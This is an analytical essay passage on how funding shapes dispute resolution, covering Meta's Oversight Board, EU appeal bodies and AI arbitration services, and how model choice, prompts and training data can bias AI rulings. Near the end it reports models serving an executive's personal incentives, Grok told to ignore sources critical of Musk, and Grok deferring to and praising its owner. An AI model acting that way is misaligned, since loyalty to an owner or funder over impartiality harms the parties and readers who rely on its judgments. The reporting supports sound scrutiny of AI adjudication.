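Meta also pays for the Oversight Board, which decides whether Meta was right to remove a post or leave it up. The board took its first cases in October 2020. Its members include law professors, journalists and former politicians. They choose cases from users' appeals and Meta's referrals. Meta has promised to obey the ruling on each post, but it can reject the board's wider recommendations as long as it responds in public.

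Facebook, now Meta, funds the Oversight Board through a trust it set up with $130 million. The Board's *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution* lists the protections: members serve fixed terms, the trust is irrevocable, and Meta cannot take back money it has already committed if it dislikes a decision.

Board members have been willing to rule against Meta. According to Gizmodo's *Facebook’s Supreme Court Receives an Appeal Every 24 Seconds*, they overturned 75 per cent of the original decisions in the 12 cases they decided in 2022. Users submitted nearly 1.3 million appeals that year, so the board took about one in 108,000. Because its members look for difficult and important cases, the 75 per cent is almost no guide to how often Meta is wrong.

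The board also reports that Meta has implemented 75 per cent of its more than 300 recommendations. That may be a little high, because the Oversight Board's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) gave almost the same figure, 74 per cent, for "implementation or progress", which would include changes that Meta had started but not finished.

When Meta dropped its American fact-checkers in January 2025, it also loosened its rules on hateful speech. Michael McConnell, a Stanford law professor on Meta's Oversight Board, signed a statement welcoming the aims of the changes, then admitted that the revision of one standard "came as a surprise to us" (Fortune, 2025). By April the board was much harsher, complaining that Meta had announced the changes hastily and outside its regular procedure (Reuters, *Meta’s oversight board rebukes company over policy overhaul*, 2025). Meta then declined to commit to any substantive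 change to the new rules, according to Engadget's *Meta tells the Oversight Board it isn't removing the word 'transgenderism'*.

In April 2026, Platformer's *Meta has discussed ending funding to the Oversight Board* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta had cut the board's funding significantly, had signalled further cuts in 2027 and 2028, and might stop paying after that. It also reported that the board's staff were expecting another round of layoffs and that Meta had been sending the board fewer cases and policy questions.

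In May, the co-chair of Meta's Oversight Board announced new funding in Carozza's *Meta Reaffirms Commitment To Oversight Board With Additional Funding*. He said it would secure the board's operations through 2028 but did not give the amount. MediaPost's *Meta To Continue Funding Oversight Board Through 2028* put it at $13 million, citing Reuters. In 2024, Meta promised at least $30 million a year for three years, according to Tolomia's (2026) *Meta is committing additional funding to keep its Oversight Board running*. The reported new sum is less than half of one year's funding under that promise.

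There is no direct evidence that the cuts were punishment for the rebuke. Platformer's sources pointed to Meta's need to save money for AI data centres, and the company was moving much of its other moderation work from people to software at the same time. Whatever the motive, the trust secured only the money that Meta had already paid in, and the board's members and staff know that Meta will decide whether they have jobs in 2029.

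### Appeal bodies that users choose

Under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the user picks the certified body that judges a dispute, whereas usually the funder does. The platform typically pays even when it wins, according to *DSA decoded #8* (2025), a guide for platforms by the law firm Freshfields, and a losing user owes the platform nothing unless they manifestly acted in bad faith.

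In *A Self-Regulatory Race to the Bottom through Out-of-Court Dispute Settlement* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), written while the law was still a draft, the lawyer Daniel Holznagel argued that dispute settlement bodies would be biased towards users. The bodies would depend on case fees, only users could bring cases, and users could go to any certified body, so a body that wanted more cases would favour them. He expected most complainants to be people whose posts a platform had removed, which would mean a lean towards free expression. If people who had reported other users' posts could also complain, he thought some bodies might specialise in being strict.

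ADR Center in Italy, for example, charges a platform €500 for a standard decision, even if the platform never responds, €250 if the platform gives way before a decision, and nothing if the complaint is inadmissible. If its evaluators reject 100 doubtful complaints as inadmissible, the centre loses up to €50,000 in fees. The law limits this incentive by barring fees that exceed a body's costs, but those costs include salaries, which a body with no cases can't pay.

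Appeals Centre Europe, in Dublin, has more complicated interests because its start-up money came from Meta through the Oversight Board's trust. Compliance Week's *Meta-backed EU appeals body facing conflicts of interest concerns* put the grant at $15 million. The centre rules on Facebook and Instagram as well as Meta's competitors TikTok and YouTube. It might favour Meta out of gratitude, or favour users to attract cases.

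Coimisiún na Meán's *Information Note re the decision to certify the Appeals Centre Europe* (2025) gives the Irish media regulator's reasons for certifying the centre. The grant was irrevocable and could not be renewed, so Meta could not take it back or hold out the prospect of more. Case handlers' pay did not depend on how they ruled or on how many cases they decided. The board of directors was the weak point, because all three founding non-executive directors were also trustees of the Oversight Board's trust when the centre applied.

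The regulator said it was satisfied that the centre operated independently of the trust "following the appointment of the new Non-Executive Directors". But it had certified the centre in September 2024, before one of the founders left and three people with no ties to social media companies joined in early 2025.

Appeals Centre Europe does not appear to favour Meta in its decisions. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers about 10,300 decisions from April 2025 to March 2026. The centre's staff saw the disputed content in 2,907 of these cases and overruled the platform in 59 per cent of those. Adding up the centre's figures for each platform gives an overrule rate of about 60 per cent for Facebook and Instagram together, 58 per cent for TikTok and 53 per cent for YouTube. The mix of cases differed between platforms, so small gaps mean little.

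The centre may lean towards users, though this is harder to establish. It overruled 52 per cent of decisions to remove a post and 63 per cent of decisions to leave up a post that someone had reported. A bias towards free expression or towards strict moderation would favour complainants mainly in one kind of case. The centre sided with them more often than not in both, as a body competing for complainants would.

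But people also tend to complain when the platform has made an obvious mistake, and platforms make many by their own account. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that they reversed about 30 per cent of the 165 million decisions that users contested through their internal appeals. Someone who then appeals to an outside body has probably thought harder about the case than the average person who clicks "appeal". The centre also rejected many complaints, agreeing with the platform in 69 per cent of cases about misinformation left up, in all 19 cases about restricted goods left up, and in about two-thirds of the few account suspensions it could examine.

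Holznagel did not foresee that campaign groups would become the repeat players. Only 16 per cent of the eligible disputes came from people who wanted their own posts restored, while 39 per cent asked the centre to have someone else's post taken down. Campaign groups sent many of these takedown requests. Three organisations that fight hate speech, in Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 cases, over a third of those the centre's staff reviewed, and won 68 per cent of their cases.

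Groups like these gain no money from a ruling, and they may win more often because they know the platforms' rules and pick strong cases. Still, like Alder Finance, they bring cases in bulk and could take them elsewhere, while the platforms, though much richer, cannot. The centre credited "strong engagement from user groups" for its busiest month.

The two bodies with the fullest figures reject platforms' assessments at different rates. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, reports that User Rights, a body in Berlin, did so in 72.1 per cent of the cases it examined on their merits, against 59 per cent at the Dublin centre. Eder and Russo work for User Rights. The gap doesn't prove bias, because users choose where to go and the two bodies accept different kinds of dispute, so it could come from the cases. Giving both bodies the same files would test this,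 but the system discourages that because, as Freshfields notes, a platform need not take part if another body has already decided the same case.

### Rulings that platforms can ignore

The Dublin centre decided 7,378 cases, or 72 per cent, in the user's favour by default because the platform did not supply the post or account material in dispute. Including these defaults, users won 88 per cent of cases, so that rate reflects platforms' lack of cooperation more than the centre's judgment of the content. The problem was worst for account suspensions, where Meta sent the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible Facebook and Instagram disputes.

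YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed for sharing users' data, according to The Sun Malaysia, and began sending content after the two signed a data-sharing agreement. The centre says some platforms claim they cannot find the material, even when the user has supplied every detail the platforms had agreed was necessary.

Default rulings may benefit the centre financially, at least in the short run. At launch it charged platforms €100 per dispute whatever the outcome, according to The European Correspondent's *You can now challenge content moderation on social media*. At that price, default cases alone would bring in about €740,000 a year for much less work than a proper review. But the centre has complained loudly about default rulings, and users who win by default and stay banned have no reason to use it again.

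Platforms often leave bans in place because the rulings are not binding. The three campaign groups' cases produced more than 1,000 decisions, and the centre knew of only a handful that platforms had carried out. In User Rights cases, content ended up as the body had recommended almost 90 per cent of the time at TikTok and about 13 per cent at Meta. Measured by whether complainants got what they had asked for, the rates were 69 per cent and below 7 per cent. Meta has to pay for these disputes and has no say in who judges them, but so far it has been able to disregard most of the results.

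## The AI arbitration services now on offer and who backs them

The American Arbitration Association now uses a language model to draft awards that a human arbitrator signs. Fortuna Arbitration, a start-up, offers a model as the sole arbitrator. Objection, a company whose backers include the investor Peter Thiel, sold verdicts by a panel of models on news stories until it took its site down in May 2026.

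### The Association's AI Arbitrator

The American Arbitration Association opened its AI arbitrator on 3 November 2025 for construction disputes between two parties who did not need a hearing (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases*, 2025). (The ICDR is the Association's international division.) The Association built the tool with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consultancy McKinsey. They trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards and on expert-labelled examples (American Arbitration Association, *AAA-ICDR to Launch AI-Native Arbitrator, Transforming Dispute Resolution*, 2025). If the arbitrators who made those awards were biased, the model may have learned the same bias.

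Under the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026), a roofer who says a builder owes her $18,000 files a short account of the dispute, the sum she wants and a copy of the contract. She pays $2,500, about 14 per cent of her claim. The builder has ten business days to accept the AI process. If he refuses, she gets the $2,500 back, and the case moves to the Association's ordinary procedure if the contract provides for arbitration there. If he accepts, she has ten business days to send in her evidence and arguments, he has ten to answer, and she has ten to reply. A counterclaim would also cost him $2,500.

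The software summarises each side's claims, exhibits and legal authorities, and both parties can correct the summaries. It also picks a human arbitrator from the Association's roster. In the process described in the National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026), the human arbitrator then reads the summaries with the parties' comments and decides the structure of the analysis. The model analyses the issues and drafts an award. The human can approve, edit or rewrite the draft, and signs the final award, normally within five business days of the deadline for the parties' comments.

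According to the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page for customers, the parties never see the model's draft or its analysis of the key issues. A roofer who loses her case, for example, can't tell whether the arbitrator worked through her invoices or accepted what the model had written.

The price may affect how closely the arbitrator checks the draft. The $2,500 has to cover both the Association's administrative fees and the arbitrator's pay. At the $300 an hour that businesses pay for an arbitrator in consumer cases, the whole sum would cover a little over eight hours. If the arbitrator starts again from the original documents, either the arbitrator or the Association loses money. That creates a financial incentive to keep the draft, whether it leans towards the roofer or the builder, so any lean is more likely to survive.

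The American Arbitration Association has also had to fix the software that guides the human review. Its *Release Notes* of July 2026 list two faults it fixed. One let arbitrators move on to the amount of the award before finishing the required feedback on the key issues, and the other let the software work out an award from an incomplete analysis. The notes also list four unsolved problems. Two could leave the case summary or the analysis of the key issues missing, and another could make a page of case highlights wrongly show that the claimant had filed no position statement. An arbitrator who relied on the highlights instead of reading the file might miss that error.

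Letting software choose the arbitrator removes much of the advantage that brokerage firms gained by striking names they knew. But a party may object to the arbitrator for bias, lack of diligence or a legal disqualification, and the Association then removes that person and the software picks another. The rules do not limit the number of objections or require the Association to find them justified. If the Association applied the rules as written, a company that knew the roster well could keep objecting until it got an arbitrator it liked.

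### From construction to insurers, consumers and employees

Few people had used the tool by spring 2026. According to *The AI Arbitrator* (2026), a guide by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, it had not produced an award by March, partly because both sides have to agree to use it. In May it still took only construction claims of up to $25,000. The Association has since opened it to commercial cases, although in July the tool accepted only claims for money and was not available for binding arbitration in California. It is unclear how many awards it has produced since March.

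The Association advertises savings of 35 to 45 per cent in cost and 20 to 25 per cent in time, figures the National Law Review attributes to early testing. In Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the Association gives a larger time saving, from 60–75 days to 30–45. But the stages up to the claimant's final reply can take 40 business days, about eight weeks, so finishing in 30–45 days depends on both sides filing early.

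The Association's expansion plans raise the repeat-player problem, which seldom comes up when small contractors fight over one invoice. It plans to move next into disputes between health insurers and the hospitals and doctors who bill them, because these disputes are numerous and each is worth little. It expects to reach consumer and employment cases eventually. The official who runs the project, quoted in Akin's *International Arbitration*, calls it a platform, "not a one-off tool". Bridget McCormack, the former chief justice of Michigan who led the Association when it launched the tool, was due to step down on 2 October 2026, according to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*, so her successor will decide how fast the project expands.

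For now, the main protection is that parties must consent to the AI process. A contract that only names the Association does not commit anyone to it. But parties can also consent before any dispute arises, so a lender could add a sentence accepting the AI process to its standard contract, much as it added the arbitration clause. The current rules let a respondent decline the AI process once a claimant has filed a case, but it is less clear whether a borrower could still decline if their contract had already accepted it.

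The Association is a not-for-profit without shareholders, so no investor can own part of both the provider and a party, as happened with the National Arbitration Forum's business partner. But it depends on businesses to name it in their contracts, and those businesses pay nearly all the fees in consumer cases. Consumers have proposed a class action in Arizona that accuses it of monopolising consumer arbitration. In Law360's *Arbitration Assoc. Wants Consumers' Monopoly Suit Tossed*, the Association answers that the consumers want to hold it liable for contracts it never entered into. This defence may well succeed, but the funder conflict remains because the companies that did write the contracts decide whether the Association gets the work.

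Customers seem to have helped persuade the Association to go ahead. Frank Rossi, its chief operating and revenue officer, initially had doubts about the AI Arbitrator, but strong interest from long-standing customers helped change his mind, according to the American Arbitration Association's *How the AAA's AI Arbitrator is Transforming Dispute Resolution*. Asking customers what they want is not improper, but an arbitration provider's long-standing customers are its repeat players, and a party that arbitrates only once has no such relationship through which to give an opinion.

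In March 2026 the Association also announced the Resolution Simulator, which it says uses the same reasoning and analysis as the AI Arbitrator (American Arbitration Association, 2026). One party to a construction dispute submits its side and receives a simulated decision, without the other party taking part. A small contractor could use it to find out whether a claim is worth $2,500. A company with 300 similar disputes could gain much more by testing different arguments, then contesting the cases it expects to win and settling the rest. Brokerage firms need years of awards to learn how human arbitrators think. A repeat player could learn a comparable amount from the simulator in an afternoon, although the simulator is an imperfect guide because it has only one side's papers.

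### Arbitrus.ai and the case for removing the human

Fortuna Arbitration was due to launch its service, Arbitrus.ai, on 3 February 2025. LawNext's *Legal Tech Startup to Launch AI-Powered Arbitration Service* (2025) identifies the people behind it as Kimo Gandall, then a student at Harvard Law School; Kenny McLaren, a computer scientist; and Brian Potts, a partner at the law firm Husch Blackwell. They said the service could fully replace human arbitrators, reach a decision within 72 hours and cut the average cost of an arbitration from $100,000 to $10,000, according to LawNext's *Is Arbitrus.ai the First True AI Judge* (2025).

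Legaltech Hub, a directory of legal software, lists the steps in a case. Either party can start one. Both upload their evidence, which may include photographs and video testimony, and each can review the other's evidence before submitting a full brief. The model can prompt both sides for more information, and the parties can cross-examine witnesses if necessary. The model then issues a binding decision, which no human arbitrator reviews or signs. Fortuna Arbitration (2025) wrote the procedural rules itself.

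There is a good case for leaving out the human. The brokerage studies found that arbitrators who want their next appointment lower their awards to get it. A language model has no fees to earn or career to protect, so it lacks that incentive. It can also examine a $30,000 dispute as thoroughly as a $3 million one. In Law360's *Founders Of 'AI Judge' Arbitrus On Arbitration Tech's Promise*, the founders predict that their system "will gradually outcompete" traditional dispute resolution. They see arbitration as a first step towards automating government more widely.

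But Fortuna needs companies to choose Arbitrus, just as a human arbitrator needs parties to choose her. The firm that writes the arbitrator's instructions now has that incentive instead of the arbitrator, and no separate person can overrule Arbitrus's decisions. Potts could also have a conflict if a client of Husch Blackwell brought a case to Arbitrus while he held shares in Fortuna, because a partner in the firm representing one party would then be a part-owner of the arbitrator.

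The founders tested Arbitrus on 100 hypothetical disputes and graded its opinions. They found no hallucinations (invented material presented as real), no incomplete responses and two sources they classed as ungrounded. That is a respectable result for early 2025, but it does not fully support their claim that Arbitrus can replace human arbitrators. They were grading their own product, and the test was small. A system that invented material in 3 per cent of its opinions would still have about a one-in-20 chance of producing 100 opinions with no inventions.

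Their measures also leave out impartiality. A model that always ruled for the party that drafted the contract could still cite real authorities, answer every question and get a perfect score. The founders could better test for this fault by rerunning the same 100 files with the parties' names swapped, or with a sentence favouring one side added to the instructions.

Legaltech Hub's undated entry lists Fortuna-Insights, Inc. as the owner of Arbitrus. It is unclear whether the service is still taking cases or has ever decided a real one.

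### Objection and the money behind it

Objection took complaints about published claims instead of legal disputes. Its founder, Aron D'Souza, is an Australian lawyer and businessman who also founded the Enhanced Games, a sports event that allows performance-enhancing drugs. Ward-Brennan reports in *Meet the startup backed by Peter Thiel* that Objection's investors include Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal and Palantir, and the technology investor Balaji Srinivasan.

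Thiel and D'Souza had worked together against the press before. In 2007 a site owned by Gawker, an American gossip publisher, reported that Thiel was gay, which he had not made public. Gawker later published part of a sex tape of the wrestler Hulk Hogan. Thiel secretly paid for Hogan's lawsuit, which D'Souza helped to organise, and in 2016 a Florida jury awarded Hogan $140 million. Gawker went bankrupt. Thiel defended funding the suit by saying that Gawker was unusually harmful. *Peter Thiel is building a parallel justice system* quotes him as saying that if the entire media had been like Gawker, taking it on would have been "like trying to boil the ocean". The article argues that he is now trying to take on the entire media through Objection.

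Filing a complaint with Objection cost between $2,000 and $15,000, according to Smith in *New Peter Thiel-backed venture lets anyone fight the press like a billionaire*. Paying the fee started an investigation, whether or not the reporter agreed. Investigators, including former FBI, NSA and CIA employees, examined the claim, and Objection promised reporters a full right of reply, including the chance to submit evidence. The investigators' findings went to a "jury" of language models. Novara Media's *A New Startup Lets Rich People Use AI to Target Journalists* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Elon Musk's xAI as the models' makers.

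Objection said it published the verdict in as little as three days, according to SAN's *This startup wants AI to police the media*. Oligarch Watch's *An oligarch's dystopian scheme to discredit journalism with AI* describes the Honor Index, a trustworthiness score that Objection gave individual reporters. The verdicts had no legal force. D'Souza told Smith that they would carry "the same authority or force as a newspaper article" and that complainants mostly wanted vindication, not money.

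D'Souza is responding to a real problem, since a false story can cost someone a job and few people can afford a libel suit. Two thousand dollars is a lot of money, but far less than a lawsuit costs, and a procedure that invites evidence from both sides might settle some disputes that would otherwise go unresolved. He also made the fair point to The Intercept that newspapers have conflicts of their own, since families such as the Murdochs and the Sulzbergers own some of the largest. But readers can compare a newspaper with its rivals, while Objection presented its rulings as the work of an impartial tribunal.

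### Who gains when complainants pay

Critics object mainly to the fee, which only the complainant pays. Nobody pays to have a story confirmed, except perhaps its publisher. A person who values a favourable verdict at $6,000 has reason to spend $2,000 on a complaint only if he thinks his chance of winning is better than one in three. If Objection got a reputation for siding with reporters, its sales would fall. Daniel Holznagel's argument about the EU's appeal bodies applies more strongly to Objection, because complainants supply both its cases and its money.

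Objection could make the same defence as the rating agencies, that nobody would pay for favourable verdicts from a tribunal known to sell them. That defence works if outsiders can recognise a bad verdict, which would be hard for some of the claims Objection took up. One was whether Joe Rogan, the podcast host, had promoted "horse dewormer" as a cure for Covid-19. Another was Senator Bernie Sanders's claim that Benjamin Netanyahu is a war criminal. Both depend partly on what the words mean, and a plausible opinion could go either way.

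The Honor Index could mislead even if every verdict were right. Suppose two reporters each get one story in 20 wrong. One covers billionaires, who can easily afford to spend $2,000 on a complaint, and draws ten complaints. The other covers school boards and draws none. If the score depends on complaints, the first reporter will look worse because their subjects are richer.

Anonymous sources pose a harder problem. Suppose three employees tell a reporter that their company hid a safety defect, on condition that she never names them. The company can give the investigators memos and sworn statements, but she can give them only her word that the employees spoke to her, or nothing if she declines to take part. A jury of models could assess that file carefully and still find a true story unsupported. Anonymous claims deserve some suspicion, and readers can't check them either. But the reporter's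 editor may know who the three people are, and Objection's investigators would not.

Using several companies' models was a sensible precaution. If four models each misjudged one claim in ten, and their errors were independent, all four would misjudge the same claim only once in 10,000. But the models were trained on much of the same text, so their errors will overlap. They also all relied on the findings of investigators Objection had engaged, so a gap in those findings would affect every juror. Reporters often write about AI companies, and in a complaint over a story about OpenAI or Google, that company's own model would have been on the jury.

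Thiel and Palantir are both frequent subjects of news coverage. Salon (2026) criticises the assumption that the people who build such tools have no stake in the results. Objection lacked the safeguards that had kept Max Mosley at a distance from the British regulator Impress's rulings. Thiel invested in the company directly, and any reporter who wrote about him could become the subject of a complaint. There is no evidence that he tried to influence a verdict.

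Objection's site went offline in late May 2026, little more than a month after launch. The company posted a notice that it was rebuilding "for an epistemic and primary sourced future", which may mean that documents will count for more and anonymous accounts for less. D'Souza told The Intercept that the reason was commercial: customers had asked for more complex investigations and were willing to pay much more for them. If so, the rebuilt service may be less useful to people of modest means, and helping them was the best argument for Objection. The service does not appear to have relaunched.

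The three services compare as follows on the routes by which money can reach a ruling.

| Route | AI Arbitrator (American Arbitration Association) | Arbitrus.ai (Fortuna Arbitration) | Objection (before it closed for rebuilding) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Not-for-profit with no shareholders | Start-up; one founder is a partner in a law firm that represents companies | Private company; Thiel, an investor, is often in the news |
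| Fees | Claimant pays $2,500, and so does a respondent who counterclaims; the Association also relies on businesses to name it in contracts | $10,000 a case, by the founders' account; the company needs parties to choose it | Complainant pays $2,000 to $15,000 |
| Choice of decision-maker | Software picks the human arbitrator; either party can object and get another | No human arbitrator; choosing the service settles who decides | Complainant starts the case without the reporter's consent; Objection chooses the investigators and the models |
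| Control of the rules or the model | The Association writes the rules and built the system with McKinsey's QuantumBlack; the parties never see the draft award | Fortuna writes the rules and runs the model | Objection sets the procedure; OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI make the models |

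## How a funder's interest can enter an AI ruling

Suppose Ruth's dispute with Alder Finance over $700 in late fees goes to an arbitration service where a language model writes the award and no human reviews it. Alder's 4,000 cases a year may affect the ruling even if Alder never asks for a favour and nobody at the service alters what the model writes. The influence can come through choices the service's managers made before Ruth's file arrived. They chose the model and its version, wrote its instructions, and decided which past cases to train it on and which disputes to accept. A manager could give a good reason for each choice while also knowing which option Alder would prefer.

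### The model and its version

The most direct test of how much the model matters comes from Kleros, a company that settles disputes online with panels of randomly selected members of the public. Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange, uses Kleros for some complaints about unauthorised withdrawals, failed transfers and disputed charges. *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* is a Wolters Kluwer article by Kleros's founder, Federico Ast, its research director, William George, and Robert Dean of its supervisory board. They gave 99 of the Lemon disputes to language models, with the same decision rules the human jurors had used.

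OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ruled for the customer in three of the 99 cases. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 14, which was closer to the human jurors' results. Ast and his colleagues then ran the same files through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, which ruled differently in 11 cases. Ten of those changes favoured Lemon and one favoured the customer, so customers won five cases instead of 14. A service that installed the update would have cut customers' wins by almost two-thirds without changing its rules.

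These figures don't show which model was right. Lemon may have deserved to win 95 per cent of the cases, and the human jurors' verdicts are a comparison, not a set of correct answers. The article also doesn't report how often each model's ruling changes when it is given the same file twice, so ordinary variation may explain a few of the flips. It is unlikely to explain their direction, because if each flip were equally likely to go either way, a split at least as lopsided as ten to one would occur only about once in 85 tries.

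The study has its own funder conflict. Kleros sells human juries, so it benefits if people distrust a single model, and the study's recommended remedy, a large panel of models, resembles Kleros's product. But the data are public, and counting 99 verdicts leaves little room for interpretation.

The choice of model also mattered in a study of Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. Holders of a crypto token called UMA vote on disputed outcomes. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026), in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, gave 259 of these disputes to five models, which could search the web but were supposed to use only information from before the vote. DeepSeek V3.1, from a Chinese developer, agreed with the voters 90 per cent of the time. A version of OpenAI's GPT-4o built for web search agreed 71 per cent of the time, a difference of 47 disputes.

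The token holders' vote is also a doubtful standard. In 2025 traders bet over $200 million on whether Volodymyr Zelenskyy, Ukraine's president, would wear a suit before July. The voters decided that the dark jacket, shirt and trousers he wore to a NATO summit were not a suit, and some traders complained that a few large token holders had too much power. A trader with money on the question would care a great deal which model replaced the voters if he knew how each one was likely to interpret the word "suit".

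### Which disputes reach the model

A company that can't choose the model may still be able to choose which of its disputes the model decides. The Lemon cases show how much that could help. If Lemon had been able to test each file on both versions of Claude and use the one that favoured it, it would have lost only the four cases in which both ruled for the customer, compared with 14 under the older version and five under the newer one.

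No service is known to offer such a menu. But the American Arbitration Association's current rules let a respondent accept the AI process in one case and refuse it in the next. A company that has learned how the model tends to rule could accept the AI process where it expects to win and use a human arbitrator in other cases. Ruth can also refuse, but with only one case she has nothing to base the decision on.

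The service's admission rules can also filter cases in a lender's favor. Suppose it accepts only disputes that documents can settle. That is sensible for a system that reads files, but it shuts out a borrower who says an Alder employee promised over the phone to waive the fee. She may be able to use a slower, more expensive procedure, but many people would give up instead. The service's published win rates would then cover only the kind of dispute in which a lender's records are strongest.

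### Who has to prove what

The burden of proof decides who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question, and it explains most of the difference between the two versions of Claude. In one of the Lemon disputes, a customer challenged a payment of about $60 to an online processor, made on a card that had been dormant since 2022. Lemon produced no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 found a strong initial case of fraud and ruled for the customer. Opus 4.8 accepted that Lemon's defence was weak but held that the customer still had to prove the claim. It reasoned that a charge from a legitimate processor pointed to a data breach elsewhere rather than a proven failure by Lemon.

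A Wolters Kluwer analysis of the models' reasoning found the same pattern in all the flipped cases. The newer version required claimants to prove their case from the documents on file, and read ambiguous contract terms in the company's favour. The same strictness led to the one case that moved towards the customer.

There is a case for each reading. Claimants normally do have to prove their claims, since otherwise anyone could report a fraud and collect. But the company holds the login and payment records, and it has little reason to produce them if the customer bears the burden of proof. The newer model's treatment of ambiguous terms is harder to defend, because courts often read an unclear standard contract against the company that wrote it. Ruth's contract doesn't specify which payment date counts, so she would probably win under the courts' approach and lose under the newer model's, without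 a factual error in either decision.

The burden of proof can decide many disputes. Suppose that in 100 disputes the records prove the company right in 55 and the customer right in ten, and settle nothing in the other 35. Customers win ten cases if they bear the burden of proof and 45 if the company does. A funder who wanted to favor the company could do so with one sentence in the rules that puts the burden on customers, and could defend it as the ordinary rule of civil procedure.

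In the Kleros experiment, nobody wrote such a sentence. The stricter reading came with the new version of the model. A provider can benefit from a change it did nothing to cause, just by keeping an update that makes its largest customer happier.

### What the instructions tell the model

The wording of a prompt alone can greatly change how a model decides. Pawar, Apte and colleagues (2025), in *DRAssist*, tested three small models on 104 Indian disputes over car insurance. Asked directly which side was stronger, Mistral's model picked the actual winner in 44 per cent of cases, worse than chance. When the researchers told the same model to rate each argument as strong or weak before choosing, it picked the winner in 77 per cent of the same cases. A different prompt can also make a model this sensitive to wording less accurate.

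The system prompt may also tell the model whom it works for. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes an experiment in which eight leading models were told they reported to a chief executive. Their recommendations served the executive's personal incentives, even at the organisation's expense. The experiment covered business decisions, and nobody has repeated it with arbitrations. Still, a provider that describes its model as an assistant to the corporate accounts team, intending only a job description, might lead it to favour those accounts.

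A funder's interest can enter a ruling through a system prompt that tells the AI which sources to ignore. In February 2025, users noticed that the system prompt for Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, told it to ignore all sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had made the change without asking anyone, and that Musk was not involved. The company removed the instruction. Babuschkin argued that the system had worked, because xAI lets users read the prompts.

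He had a point, but parties to an arbitration ordinarily can't see the instructions. If the chatbot had been judging a complaint by Musk against a reporter, it would have ignored the reporter's best sources and might truthfully have reported finding no evidence for the story.

Less blatant wording is harder to object to. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that in July 2025 xAI told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. The same instructions asked it to search for sources representing all sides. Many people would agree that newspapers have biases, but in a tribunal such as Objection, this assumption would put one side at a disadvantage in every case.

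Even the order in which a model reads the briefs can affect its ruling. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) reports an experiment in which three commercial models chose the better of two answers. Swapping the order changed each model's verdict in more than 45 per cent of cases. These were older models comparing chatbot answers, so the figure may not apply to legal briefs. A provider could largely fix this by running every case in both orders, but one that always put the claimant's brief first might never notice the problem.

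### What past cases teach

Pawar and colleagues also tested their models on domain-name disputes, using 351 rulings from the World Intellectual Property Organization in which the registrant had filed a defence. Trademark owners had won two-thirds of these disputes. All three models ruled for the owners more often than that, and Mistral's did so in all but two disputes. No setting correctly identified more than 31 per cent of the cases that registrants had won.

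The researchers left the cause for later work. The models may have been trained on published rulings, which give a distorted picture. Pawar and colleagues started with 3,681 decisions from 2021 and discarded more than 90 per cent because the registrant had not replied. If trademark owners won all the discarded cases, they won 97 per cent of the year's cases. A model trained on the full set could learn that owners nearly always win without learning that this is usually because the registrant did not reply.

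Debt disputes carry the same risk, because most of a lender's past awards are wins that the borrower didn't contest. A model trained on them might treat Ruth as another borrower certain to lose, even though she replied and has bank records. This could happen if a funder donated its archive, or even without a donation if the provider trained the model on every award it has. In domain-name cases, the trademark owner picks the provider, so the provider would have little commercial reason to correct a model that favoured owners.

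Training also seems to give models a general style of judging. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran 2026), whose results Objection's founder cited, repeated with GPT-4o an experiment in which 31 American federal judges had decided a simulated appeal in a war crimes case. The defendant either was remorseful and had worked for reconciliation after the war, or mocked the tribunal. The precedent either supported the conviction or pointed to reversing it. The defendant's character was legally irrelevant, but it influenced the judges, who tended to give little weight to precedent. Law students in a later experiment mostly followed the precedent, as did GPT-4o, and tests on numerous other models largely confirmed the GPT-4o result.

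A model that follows the contract closely should be less likely to favour the more likeable party, but in a consumer dispute, one party wrote that contract. If Alder's next contract counts payments only from the day they arrive, such a model is likely to apply the clause every time. A human arbitrator might look for a way round it for a borrower who had paid on the due date. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether arbitrators should do that, but the strict approach makes drafting contracts more valuable to the companies that do it.

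### When the model's maker or owner has a stake

The company that built the model has no stake in Ruth's dispute. That would change if a publisher were in arbitration with OpenAI, or if someone complained about a story on Google to Objection, whose jury included a Google model.

The Grok episode of July 2025 suggests that an owner's views may influence an AI's answers without any instruction from the owner. MacRumors' *Grok 4 'Truth-Seeking' AI Consults Musk's Stance on Sensitive Topics* (2025) reports that when the data scientist Jeremy Howard asked Grok 4 about Israel and Palestine, 54 of the 64 citations in its answer concerned Musk's views. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, asked the chatbot whom it supported and requested a one-word answer. It searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel". Another user got "Palestine" after Grok searched for its own earlier statements. When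 Willison asked whom "one" should support, Grok ran a broader search and gave a long comparison of both sides.

Grok 4's system prompt contained nothing about Musk. Willison guessed that the model looked up Musk's opinion when asked for its own because it knew that xAI had built it and that Musk owned xAI. The company gave much the same explanation a few days later and added a line telling Grok to rely on independent analysis. The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk’s views* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works". That November, Grok was declaring Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James. Musk blamed manipulative prompts from users, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise*.

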